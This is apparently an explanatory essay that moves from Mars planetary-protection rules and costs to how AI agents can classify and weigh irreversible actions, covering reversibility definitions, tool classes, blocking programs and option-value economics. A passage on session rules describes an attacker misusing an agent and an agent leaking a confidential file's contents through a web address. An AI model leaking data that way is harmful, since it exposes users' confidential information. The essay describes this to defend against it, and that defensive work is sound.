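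Brener and Cockell go further and argue that the chance of microbial growth in the Coleman-Sagan formula should be either 0 or 1. They compare planets with islands, where ecologists study whether newly arrived species persist. The outcome depends on the rates at which the microbes divide, $\mu$, and die, $\lambda$. If $\mu$ is at least as large as $\lambda$, the microbes colonise the place, however slowly they grow. If $\mu$ is smaller, they eventually die out, and planners need to know whether this will happen before scientists come to search for life. Brener and Cockell point out that when nothing grows in a flask, microbiologists try a different medium rather than preparing many flasks in the hope that one will succeed.

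This is too simple for a few microbes in a barely suitable place, as Brener and Cockell partly concede. In the standard model of random births and deaths, when $\mu$ is larger than $\lambda$, the descendants of $n$ microbes all die out with probability

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)^n$$

If microbes divide 25% faster than they die, the descendants of a single microbe die out 80% of the time, but those of ten microbes all die out only about 11% of the time. Releasing fewer microbes would therefore still reduce the risk.

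A probability can also express ignorance. In Harrison and North's extreme case, Mars suits either every Earth microbe or none, and a planner who does not know which still has to decide whether to heat-sterilize the lander. Brener and Cockell would first ask whether any known microbe could grow or stay dormant for long at the destination, and would estimate the chance of delivering one only if the answer is yes. That order is sensible, but they acknowledge that for many microbes nobody has measured division and death separately, even when only temperature varies. Mars adds salt, low pressure, radiation and toxic perchlorates, so for most places there we will not be able to answer the first question for some time.

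### The cost of compliance

Fairén and colleagues called the cleaning requirements for special regions "cost-prohibitive", while Rummel and Conley denied that they were so expensive. ESA has since examined its own missions. In *Testing the hypothesis*, a presentation from ESA's Independent Safety Office, Sinibaldi (2026) estimates that planetary protection took up to or around 5% of a Mars lander's total cost, including staff, facilities, consumables and changes to design and operations. For JUICE, which relied on calculations of collision risk, the share was well below 1%. The calculations took about eight months of extra staff time, and the spacecraft would have needed most of the protective measures anyway to survive the radiation around Jupiter.

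On the Rosalind Franklin rover project, planetary protection money paid for about 12,205 microbiological tests on the rover and the module that carries it to Mars, and for around nine engineers and five laboratory technicians. The part of the rover that handles samples may have at most 0.03 spores per square metre, one ten-thousandth of the density that COSPAR allows on an ordinary lander.

More than half of the cost of planetary protection for ESA's landers went into facilities and new methods. Later missions could save money by reusing these, but reuse is not always possible. The facilities alone may have cost 10–15% of the budget for Beagle 2, the British-led lander of 2003, but the cleanroom was too small for ESA's next rover. Some of the spending also served the science, because instruments that look for traces of life need clean surfaces regardless of COSPAR's rules.

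The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because ESA's contracts prevented Sinibaldi from publishing absolute costs. It also doesn't settle the argument with Fairén and colleagues. ESA prepared none of its three landers for a special region, so the 5% is the cost of following rules that kept them out of the disputed places. It leaves out the value of any discovery that a lander missed by staying away.

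### What the rules should protect

Fairén and colleagues asked what the rules protect if nobody has confirmed a single special region. One answer is that protection has to come before confirmation, because afterwards it may be too late. But their question also exposes a disagreement about purpose, since people may want to protect the scientific evidence, any native life, or Mars as an untouched place, and each aim calls for different rules.

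COSPAR's policy emphasises protecting the evidence, since it forbids jeopardising investigations of possible extraterrestrial life. Even dead microbes matter for this purpose, because their remains can cause false readings. A reliable way to tell Earth life from Martian life would remove much of the danger, and protection could end once scientists had finished their search. Brener and Cockell accept a probability limit for this purpose, since contaminants matter if they arrive, even if they cannot grow.

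Protecting native life would require almost the reverse. A dead spore could do it little harm, but a living one might compete or exchange genes with it, and identifying the spore as terrestrial would not remove it. The discovery of Martian life would complete the search, but it would also be the strongest reason to tighten the rules. Rummel and Conley warned of gene exchange, and Fairén and colleagues accused them of contradicting themselves because they had also argued that Martian life might not use DNA or RNA. The two warnings cannot both come true, but until we know what Martian life is like, a cautious planner can reasonably prepare for either.

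COSPAR's rules do little to satisfy someone who values Mars as an untouched place. They allow a lander to arrive with hundreds of thousands of spores, and the period of protection is measured in decades. Someone with this view would consider even a clean lander a lasting change.

### Crews and private companies

Fairén and colleagues believe that planetary protection in its present form will end when the first astronaut steps onto Mars. Wind could carry a crew's microbes into special regions, and extracting water from the soil would bring people and their equipment close to any damp ground. Rummel and Conley replied that COSPAR has had principles for crewed missions since 2008, but they agreed that a crew will inevitably bring a large population of microbes. The principles can limit how far the contamination spreads, but they cannot keep Mars as clean as the rules for robots do.

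Some research therefore has to happen before people arrive, whatever one thinks of the rules for robots. *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* (Cowing, 2026) reports that a working group is now setting out which Mars science to do before then. Fairén and colleagues called for such a search in 2017, and Rummel and Conley replied that there was "still time to explore Mars properly". The time left depends partly on private companies, which may get a crew to Mars before NASA does.

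Beresheet, a private lander from the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon in April 2019. It carried thousands of dried tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long that can survive for years without water. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American nonprofit with a payload on the lander, had included them without making the proper disclosure before the launch.

The tardigrades are unlikely to do any damage, because they need liquid water to revive and the lunar surface has none. COSPAR also sets no limit on microbes for lunar landers. But nobody can currently retrieve the animals, and no regulator had a chance to assess them. Cleaner assembly would not have kept them out, since somebody put them on board deliberately. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their private missions, but a government can only review what a company declares, and a company may not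 know everything its customers have packed. An undeclared payload of this kind could do real harm on Mars.

### The 2026 revision

In August 2026 NASA invited outside experts to join M-FORCE, a team that would reassess the risk of contaminating Mars (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). NASA asked them to use more than 60 years of data on the Martian atmosphere and surface to propose new ranges for the chances that a microbe escapes from a spacecraft, survives and grows. They would also examine whether the cleaning practices inherited from the Viking missions are effective. The team's work covers orbiters and ordinary landers, but not missions that look for living organisms or enter special regions.

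NASA chose eight outside members, including microbiologists, planetary scientists and a law professor. They met in Cleveland and were due to give the Administrator their findings within weeks of late October, according to *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026). NASA intends to publish the findings after approving them, but apparently had not published them by early December. Three months is enough time to reanalyse old data, but hardly enough to measure how microbes divide and die under Martian conditions.

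Isaacman's directive, made public on 29 September, orders NASA to return immediately to what he calls the original limit, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per mission, while the team continues its assessment. NASA must also replace detailed rules on spore counts with calculations of how microbes escape, travel and survive. Missions that actively search for life keep their existing requirements. By December 2026, NASA's planetary protection officer must deliver recommendations for all the bodies that NASA explores.

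Isaacman's new baseline is looser than the 1964 limit. It applies to the chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there, while the 1964 limit applied to the chance that a lander carried any living organism. The unsterilised lander in the earlier worked example would meet Isaacman's limit but fail the old one. Isaacman wants to "further reduce this threshold" later, which, taken literally, would make his limit stricter.

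A per-mission limit does not cap the total either. Ten missions at Isaacman's limit would use up COSPAR's default of 1 in 1,000 for all missions together. Isaacman writes that the original 50-year period is now ending, which is consistent with counting from the Viking missions. But COSPAR now counts from each launch, so the period for the Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, runs until 2070.

The exception for life-seeking missions keeps a rover's own microbes out of its samples. It does not protect the samples from microbes that an earlier, dirtier lander left at the same site, and that risk depends heavily on whether spores stay close to the spacecraft that brought them. The exception also does not satisfy Fairén and colleagues, who wanted lighter requirements specifically for missions that search for life.

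COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection met on the day the directive became public and, after a year of consultation, endorsed a change of its own. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that the panel would keep the present rules for Mars and add a second way to comply. A mission could model its own contamination routes and show that the chance of a contamination event is at most 1 in 10,000 over the 50-year period. Mars orbiters already have a similar option, which the Emirates Mars Mission used.

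That team could use orbital mechanics to calculate its chance of hitting Mars. A lander's team that wants to avoid the spore limits will also need a figure for the chance of growth. If each team may choose its own figure, a mission that fails the spore limits could pass by assuming a lower chance of growth. M-FORCE's ranges could prevent this if NASA and COSPAR made them binding on every mission.

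The proposal still needed final approval from COSPAR's Bureau when the panel endorsed it. Isaacman's directive tells NASA staff to consult COSPAR where appropriate, but "without presuming commitments or timelines". Because COSPAR's policy is voluntary, NASA could apply its own limit even if the Bureau rejected the proposal.

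## Deciding which actions are irreversible

A mission team knows in advance from COSPAR's categories which destinations need protection. An AI agent needs a similar list for its actions, but the list is hard to draw up because every action changes something permanently. Opening a file, for example, adds a line to a log, warms a processor and uses time that can't be recovered. A ban on all irreversible change would therefore forbid every action, and even inaction, because time would still pass.

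The definition of an irreversible action used so far avoids most of this problem, because it depends only on whether a particular actor can restore what matters. It leaves open how soon and at what cost the actor must be able to do so, and who decides what matters. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes insuring agents' actions one at a time, under a contract that would settle these points. The parties list the parts of the world that count, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and access rights. An action needs a price only if it changes something on the list compared with doing nothing, and the agent alone cannot freely undo the change within agreed limits on time and cost. The lost second doesn't count because it would also pass if the agent did nothing, and the warm processor doesn't count because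 it isn't on the list.

Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on the circumstances. In *PERMANENCE*, a training environment for language-model agents, a delete command can be undone only if a backup or other copy exists. If a trash folder empties after 30 days, a file in it can be recovered only until then.

With this answer, somebody has to choose the list and the limits, and a careless choice can make almost anything look reversible. For example, if the list omits access rights, an agent could lock out the only administrator and this wouldn't count as a change.

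### Plans that lead back

The exact definitions come from automated planning, a field that looks for sequences of actions leading from one state to another. In the simplest case, every action has one certain outcome. Write $a[s]$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. According to Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, the action is reversible in a set of states if, for every state $s$ in the set where the agent can take it, there is a sequence of actions $\pi$ that leads back:

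$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

An agent can undo loading any package onto any truck by unloading it. Some other actions can be undone only if the agent knows what the state was before. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tossing a coin. If the coin lay heads up before, the agent can keep tossing it until it shows heads again, and if it lay tails up, until it shows tails. No single procedure works for both cases, because the coin doesn't show how it lay before the toss. Similarly, an agent that overwrites a file could write the old text back only if it knew what that text was.

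The coin also has an uncertain outcome, as many real actions do. For these, Med and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reversibility, and Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a budget $k$:

- An action is *weakly reversible* if the agent has a policy that may lead back to the earlier state from every possible outcome.
- It is *strongly reversible* if the agent has a policy that must eventually lead back, whatever happens on the way.
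- It is weakly reversible *within cost k* if the cheapest successful return from each outcome costs at most $k$, and strongly reversible within $k$ if even the most expensive return does.

Suppose someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and nobody in the example can repair glass, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. Med and colleagues then change the example so that the window breaks only in a draught. The person can now close the door first, trying again if it doesn't catch, and then safely close the window, so airing the room is strongly reversible. This assumes that a door that can close will do so if someone tries often enough.

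Canonaco and colleagues illustrate the role of the budget with a shopping agent that has an item in its cart and places the order. Every action costs 1, except that returning a delivered item costs 10. If the shop has not yet shipped the item, the agent can cancel the order, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the shop has shipped it, the agent has to return the item before searching for it and adding it to the cart again, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Placing the order is therefore weakly reversible within a budget of 12, but not within a smaller one.

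Removing an item from the cart is not strongly reversible within any budget. The item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it back, and the agent then has to search again. The agent will eventually succeed, but the number of attempts it will need can't be known in advance. Adding the item in the first place is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, because the agent can either remove it or, if it has become unavailable, repeat the search.

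Canonaco and colleagues do not assign probabilities. If adding the item worked half the time, undoing a shipped order would cost 14 on average and at most 20 about 97% of the time. A user may find that acceptable even though the worst-case cost is unbounded. The cost is unbounded only because the definition requires a return to exactly the earlier state, with the item in the cart. Someone who regrets a purchase usually just wants the money back. If only the money matters and the shop refunds in full, the agent can stop after cancelling or returning the order, and the order is strongly reversible within 10.

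They suggest letting an agent act alone when the strong budget is small and having it ask a person otherwise. Of 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, their method found a possible way to reverse 900, but it could bound the worst-case cost for only 383. It proved 158 irreversible and left 813 undecided.

Part of the difficulty is computational. In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding weak reversibility is as hard as ordinary planning, and that deciding strong reversibility takes exponential time in the worst case. For general templates such as "load any package onto any truck", Morak and colleagues showed that no algorithm can settle every case unless the set of objects is fixed. Software agents face a bigger obstacle, because all these methods need a complete model of what each action can do. Nobody has such a model of a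 company's mailboxes and databases, so developers usually sort actions into classes by hand.

### Classes for software agents

Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four in *Revisable by Design* because they study how well an agent can adapt when its user changes the request halfway through. The examples in the table are Waghmare and Sufi's labels for tools that work with databases or with Git, a program that stores successive versions of files.

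| Class | Way back | Example | Suggested policy | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Listing changes in Git | Act alone | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving a version in Git | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget | Compensable |
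| R3, hard to recover | A person or outside process has to help, or the effort has no limit | Clearing Git's list of changes to be saved | Ask each time | None |
| R4, irreversible | None | Running a command that changes database entries | Never act without explicit permission | Irreversible |

Waghmare and Sufi put an action in R1 only if it meets three requirements for exact restoration: there is a full record, the agent can write it back itself, and there are no outside observers. An audit log can satisfy the first requirement without the other two. Waghmare and Sufi put sending content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterward, because it always fails the third requirement.

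They make an exception for notifications that a system sends as a by-product. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails everyone invited, the action's class depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back. This exception keeps most office work out of R4, but the line is hard to draw because the people invited have learned something in either case.

Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, which is reasonable for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked password. The stricter rule of treating every sent email as irreversible is safer when the agent cannot judge what a message gives away, though it means asking permission for every email. Their classification also has no counterpart to R3, so an action that only a system administrator can undo would count as compensable or irreversible depending on how much time or money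 the help takes. Their term for actions that change nothing, "idempotent", is misleading because programmers use it for any action that has no further effect when repeated, including switching a setting on.

They derive a *reversibility ratio* from their classes, which is the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They argue that a lower ratio makes it harder to change course, however good the agent is, and that only better tools can remove this difficulty, such as a payment service that adds a way to cancel. The conclusion about tools is sound, but the ratio is a crude guide because it counts tools rather than uses. An agent with one irreversible tool out of ten may never call it or may call it a hundred times.

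Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. Their registry, which they drafted with AI assistance, lists 333 of these tools as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, it puts only 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. Any tool that is missing from the registry and has no trusted description counts as R4, so an omission leads to an unnecessary question rather than a lost file. A company can move an action to R1 by saving the relevant state beforehand, but if the save fails, the action returns to its stricter class.

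To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry. This share does not measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had suggested them. The sample was also unrepresentative because it included every R1 and R2 tool. The direction of the disagreement is more informative. Sufi's ratings were stricter than the registry for 67 tools and more lenient for only six. The sample contained all 31 tools labelled R1, but the review gave only two tools that label. The R1 labels held up worst, and errors in them do the most damage because agents may act in R1 without asking first.

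Some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about who might be watching or who could make the repair. Whether an action can be undone also depends on circumstances that a tool's name does not reveal. For example, Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

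They also tested restoring a file that a colleague had since changed. When the colleague and the agent had edited different paragraphs, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that compared the saved copy with both later versions removed only the agent's edit, again in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added.

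These cases are few, small and chosen to test particular claims, so they cannot show how often such losses occur. But they expose a gap in the planning definition. Restoring the old copy satisfies $\pi[a[s]] = s$ because it returns the file to its state before the agent touched it. For agents that share files with people, a test of recovery also has to check that everyone else's later changes survive.

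### Estimating reversibility without a ready label

A developer may not want to judge every action in advance, and whether a tool should be labelled reversible or irreversible may depend on the situation. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for a way to undo an agent's planned actions before the agent takes them. An expert still has to write down which tool undoes which and what is lost in the process. When the agent proposes a series of calls, the program goes through them from last to first, looks for an action that undoes each one and checks any conditions against the current records.

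Each undoing step $u$ gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores as high as the expert's confidence in it. An inverse that works only under a condition scores 0 if the condition fails. Compensation loses points in proportion to the loss, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% give 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Using something up for good or affecting the outside world scores 0. The whole path $\pi$ is only as good as its weakest step:

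$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

In the main experiment, the program blocked every change that scored below 0.80 or could not be fully undone. Kang and colleagues tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average score for completing tasks rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. It rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for the small model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, but fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for the larger gpt-oss-120B on shop tasks.

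The program often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for. In the shopping example above, returning the item was the way to undo a purchase. A search that checks one action at a time can therefore block a repair because the repair is itself hard to undo. The search also may not have contributed to the gains. On airline tasks, a version that had no usable inverses, and so blocked nearly every change, improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. We can't tell from the scores whether the blocked actions were dangerous, because they measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

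A language model can also act as judge, which requires no list of inverses. Kang and colleagues adapted an earlier method, InferAct, in which a second model judges from the conversation whether the proposed action fits what the user wants. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, scores rose in nine of the 18 combinations. The judge did worse than the inverse search with all six models on airline tasks but better with five of the six on shop tasks, perhaps because it could consider that the customer had asked for a return. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so a current model would probably judge better.

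This kind of judge gives a verdict but no recovery path that anyone could check, and it can miss details. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, the AI system suggested R0 for a tool that searches web pages, overlooking an option that makes the tool write its results to a file.

Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to learn reversibility from experience. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, defined the degree of reversibility of an action within $K$ steps as the highest chance, under any policy $\pi$, of returning to the starting state $s$ in that time:

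$$\phi_K(s,a)=\sup_\pi\, p_\pi\left(\text{return to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid s,a\right)$$

Calculating directly whether an action can be undone is hard, so one method uses the order of events as a substitute. An agent may see a whole vase and later a broken one, but never the reverse. The method takes pairs of observations from the agent's history, shuffles each pair and trains a neural network to predict which came first. If the network predicts the order with near certainty, the change is probably irreversible. If its predictions are no better than chance, the events occur in both orders. The agent can then reject any action whose estimated reversibility falls below a chosen threshold and pick another.

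The network can wrongly classify a habitual order of events as irreversible. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, the order looks fixed even though the door opens both ways. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledged this problem and relied on agents that keep learning and act with some randomness. The network can also wrongly classify an action as reversible. The researchers proved that events that rarely occur in reverse order are hard to reverse under the agent's current behaviour, but not that the agent can reliably get back when events occur in both orders. If the observations include a clock, every event comes in only one order and everything looks irreversible. The network must also learn from examples of irreversible harm, such as broken vases, so recorded or simulated experience is the only sensible source when real files are at stake.

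In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) criticised the method because it depends on the agent's habits, looks at only a short time window, uses one threshold for all situations and cannot undo a mistake. They replaced the network with a running average of how often the agent returns to a state within $K$ steps of leaving it. This average also depends on habit, since an agent that never tries to go back will appear unable to. In a simple grid world with a cliff, their approach reduced falls by more than 99.8%, but they credit this mainly to a second mechanism, which returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move. This is always possible in a simulation, but not after an agent has, for example, sent an email.

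### When harmless steps are irreversible together

In theory, an agent can undo a series of steps by retracing them, provided that each step is reversible in the state in which the agent takes it. Whether a step is reversible can change as the state changes. For example, deleting either an original or its backup is harmless while the other exists, but an agent that relies on fixed labels for which actions are reversible may delete both and lose the data. Checking the current state before each call prevents this, provided that the check covers the backup.

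Information can leak in a similar way. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and opening a web page normally doesn't either. But an agent that has read the file can put its contents into the web address it requests, which gives them to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a rule that once an agent has read any data in a session, every tool that could send data out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

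They applied the session rule to recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attacker had misused the agent and the action responsible could be identified. The session rule would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every write would have stopped 18. The session rule would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web pages as a possible leak. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. Because these were recordings, nobody knows whether users would have refused the dangerous requests.

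Costs can also build up even when each step stays within its limit. Ten actions that are each reversible within a cost of 5 may cost 50 to undo together. The weakest-step score in Kang and colleagues' program does not reflect this buildup, because ten cancellations that each lose 10% get the same score as one.

Chen avoids the problem by charging for the running total. If the total charge on $E$ dollars of spending is $E^2/1000$ dollars, a single payment of 100 dollars incurs a charge of 10 dollars. If the agent instead makes ten payments of 10 dollars, the charge is 10 cents on the first and 1.90 dollars on the last, and the charges again total 10 dollars. An agent therefore gains nothing by dividing a large commitment into small ones. This holds only while somebody keeps a single total. An operator who can open a new session or send payments through a second agent may be able to start again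 from zero.

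## Weighing a reversible route against an irreversible one

An agent that knows it cannot undo an action still has to decide whether to take it. Suppose it can delete some old data, which frees storage worth 10 points. With probability $p$, somebody will need the data, and the agent loses 100 points if it has deleted them. The agent can also wait a day, which loses it 3 points, and by then it will know whether anybody needs the data.

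Deleting now earns 10 points but loses 100 with probability $p$, so its expected value is 10 − 100$p$. An agent that waits will delete the data only if nobody needs them. Waiting loses 3 points in any case and earns 10 with probability 1 − $p$, so its expected value is 7 − 10$p$. The two are equal when $p$ is 1/30, or about 3.3%. Below that the agent should delete at once, and just above it the agent should wait.

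A simpler agent might delete whenever the average result of deleting is positive, which it is for any chance below 10%. If the chance is between 3.3% and 10%, that agent deletes data it should have asked about. Economists identified this mistake half a century ago in decisions about forests.

### Why averages favour the irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes by their averages, Henry found, choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind taking risks. The argument has four premises:

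1. The planner cannot undo one of the choices. Once a road has replaced the forest, no later decision brings the forest back.
2. The planner can still change the other choice. A forest that stands today can make way for a road next year.
3. The planner does not yet know which will turn out better.
4. The planner will learn more before deciding again, and will be free to act on it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof that averages then favour the road. Write $B(0,\theta)$ for the later benefit if the forest still stands and $B(1,\theta)$ for the later benefit if the road has replaced it, where $\theta$ is whatever the planner does not yet know. A planner who builds now can expect $\mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]$, and no discovery will change the outcome. A planner who waits can learn $\theta$ and then pick the better of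 the two. A calculation with averages picks first:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}\right]\;\ge\;\max\{\mathbb{E}[B(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]\}$$

The left side is never smaller, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts does at least as well in every case as someone who chooses beforehand. Using averages therefore underestimates the value of waiting but gives the correct value of building.

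The proof establishes a bias toward waiting, but it doesn't show that waiting is always best. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be the right one. If there is only a 1% chance that somebody needs the old data, deleting now is worth 9 points and waiting is worth 6.9, so the agent should delete.

### Option value and quasi-option value

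*Option value* is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open until the agent knows more. Arrow and Fisher measured it as *quasi-option value*, the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning. They chose a longer name because economists already used "option value" for a quantity related to people's dislike of risk. According to Fisher, that older quantity can be negative, unlike quasi-option value.

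If there is a 5% chance that somebody needs the data, waiting with learning is worth 6.5 points. An agent that waits but learns nothing must still decide from the averages, so it deletes the data a day later and loses 3 points by waiting, which leaves 5 − 3 = 2. The quasi-option value is therefore 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 points.

| Chance that somebody needs the data | Delete now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Best choice |
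|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 6.9 | 6 | 0.9 | Delete now |
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 20% | −10 | 5 | −3 | 8 | Wait |
| 80% | −70 | −1 | −3 | 2 | Keep the data without checking |

The last row assumes that the agent can keep the data permanently for a score of 0. Above 70%, the answer is so likely to be "keep" that finding out isn't worth losing 3 points.

When $p$ is at most 10%, the quasi-option value is 90$p$, because with probability $p$ the agent avoids a deletion that would have lost it 90 points on balance. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when waiting loses more than the information is worth on average. By this rule, the agent should delete at once only if the 3 points lost by waiting exceed 90$p$, which again puts the break-even point at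 $p$ = 1/30.

Writers on investment use "option value" for another quantity. Traeger (2013) showed in *What's the Option?* that the version in Dixit and Pindyck's investment textbook differs from quasi-option value, though Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the agent waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's version measures how much better off the agent is for being able to wait at all. At 5%, quasi-option value is 4.5 points and Dixit and Pindyck's version is 1.5, the difference between waiting (6.5) and deleting now (5). *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that name for a formula that calculates Dixit and Pindyck's version.

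The difference matters to a designer correcting an agent that calculates with averages. Arrow and Fisher suggested treating quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible choice, much as an impact penalty takes points off an agent's reward. A tax of 4.5 points lowers the value of deleting now from 5 to 0.5, below the 2 points the agent expects from waiting, so it waits. A tax of 1.5 would lower it only to 3.5, and the agent would still wrongly delete. An agent that already allows for learning needs no tax. Fisher and Hanemann agree with an earlier critic that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis, not a separate benefit to include in it. At a 2% chance, deleting now is worth 8 points and waiting 6.8. If the agent added the quasi-option value of 1.8 to waiting, it would count the same benefit twice and wait when it should delete.

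### Epstein's conditions

Deleting a dataset is an all-or-nothing choice, but an agent may also have to decide how much of something to use up. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether the prospect of better information still favours caution in such cases. He proved that for all-or-nothing choices, this prospect never makes the irreversible option more attractive. He found the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over, provided that the total benefit is the sum of each period's benefits.

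The effect can fail when somebody divides wealth between spending now and saving. Spent money is gone, so saving is the flexible choice, and expecting news about future returns is a reason to save more. But somebody who expects to use that news to invest well later is also better off, and can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, which reason is stronger depends on a number $\alpha$ that is higher the more the person dislikes uneven spending over time. The prospect of better information raises saving if $\alpha$ is below 1, lowers it if $\alpha$ is above 1, and doesn't change it if $\alpha$ is 1.

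His general condition concerns $J(x,\xi)$, the best average result available to someone who chooses the amount $x$ now and later holds the beliefs $\xi$ about the world. The effect of better information on the choice of $x$ depends on how $J_x$, the benefit of a little more $x$, varies with those beliefs. If $J_x$ is convex in $\xi$, so that its average over any two sets of beliefs is at least its value at the beliefs halfway between them, better information raises $x$ or leaves it unchanged. If $J_x$ is concave, better information lowers $x$ or leaves it unchanged. If $J_x$ is neither, better information can raise or lower $x$.

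Epstein also found an ambiguous result for a firm that must buy machinery before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that this is no exception. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machinery leaves the firm the widest range of possible output, and if they cannot, a large stock does. In each case, better information moves the firm toward the more flexible stock. This is a sensible way to think about a factory, but somebody must work out which choice is flexible before using the theory to choose.

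Narain and colleagues accept two real failures, a numerical example with an unusual benefit function and Epstein's saver. In their simulations, the saver's behaviour came from an unwillingness to shift spending between periods, not from dislike of risk. They consider both cases special, and for most of a software agent's tasks they are probably right. But an agent that manages someone's living expenses is in a similar position to the saver, and it should not hold money back merely because more information is coming.

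### When waiting teaches nothing

The fourth premise fails more often than Epstein's conditions do. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. In that case, the agent with the old data would lose 3 points by waiting and learn nothing, so at 5% it should delete at once.

Real checks are usually somewhere in between. Suppose the agent asks around, and anyone who needs the data replies with probability $q$, which might be below 1 because some colleagues are on holiday. If there is a 5% chance that someone needs the data, the check saves 4.5$q$ points on average and loses 3 points to the delay, so it is worthwhile only if $q$ is above two thirds. Sending a question to an unread mailbox wouldn't justify the delay, even though it would make the agent look careful to someone reading the log.

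Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. They agree that when acting is the only way to learn, the case for some action is stronger. But they add that people usually learn about environmental costs from separate research, and that much depends on how large the first step has to be. An exploratory well commits a company to far less than an oilfield does. In the dispute over special regions on Mars, the equivalent of an exploratory well would be a single very clean rover.

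Software agents can often test the effect of an action reversibly. Instead of deleting a folder to see whether anyone complains, an agent can move it somewhere else and leave it there for a while. The trial has to last long enough to catch infrequent use. If an accountant opens the records once a year, a day without complaints is little evidence that nobody needs them.

### When waiting is also irreversible

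In the deletion example, waiting loses 3 points and destroys nothing. In climate policy, the OECD chapter identifies irreversible effects of both waiting and acting. A government that delays cutting emissions lets greenhouse gases build up that will stay in the air for centuries, while one that acts early spends money on equipment that it cannot get back if the danger turns out to be small. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes how writers have used the same theory to argue for opposite policies. The American judge Richard Posner wanted early cuts as a way of buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later, while others concluded that governments should invest less until they knew more. Sunstein thought that the losses from warming justified the investment, but this conclusion depends on a judgement about the size of the losses, which cannot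 be derived from the theory.

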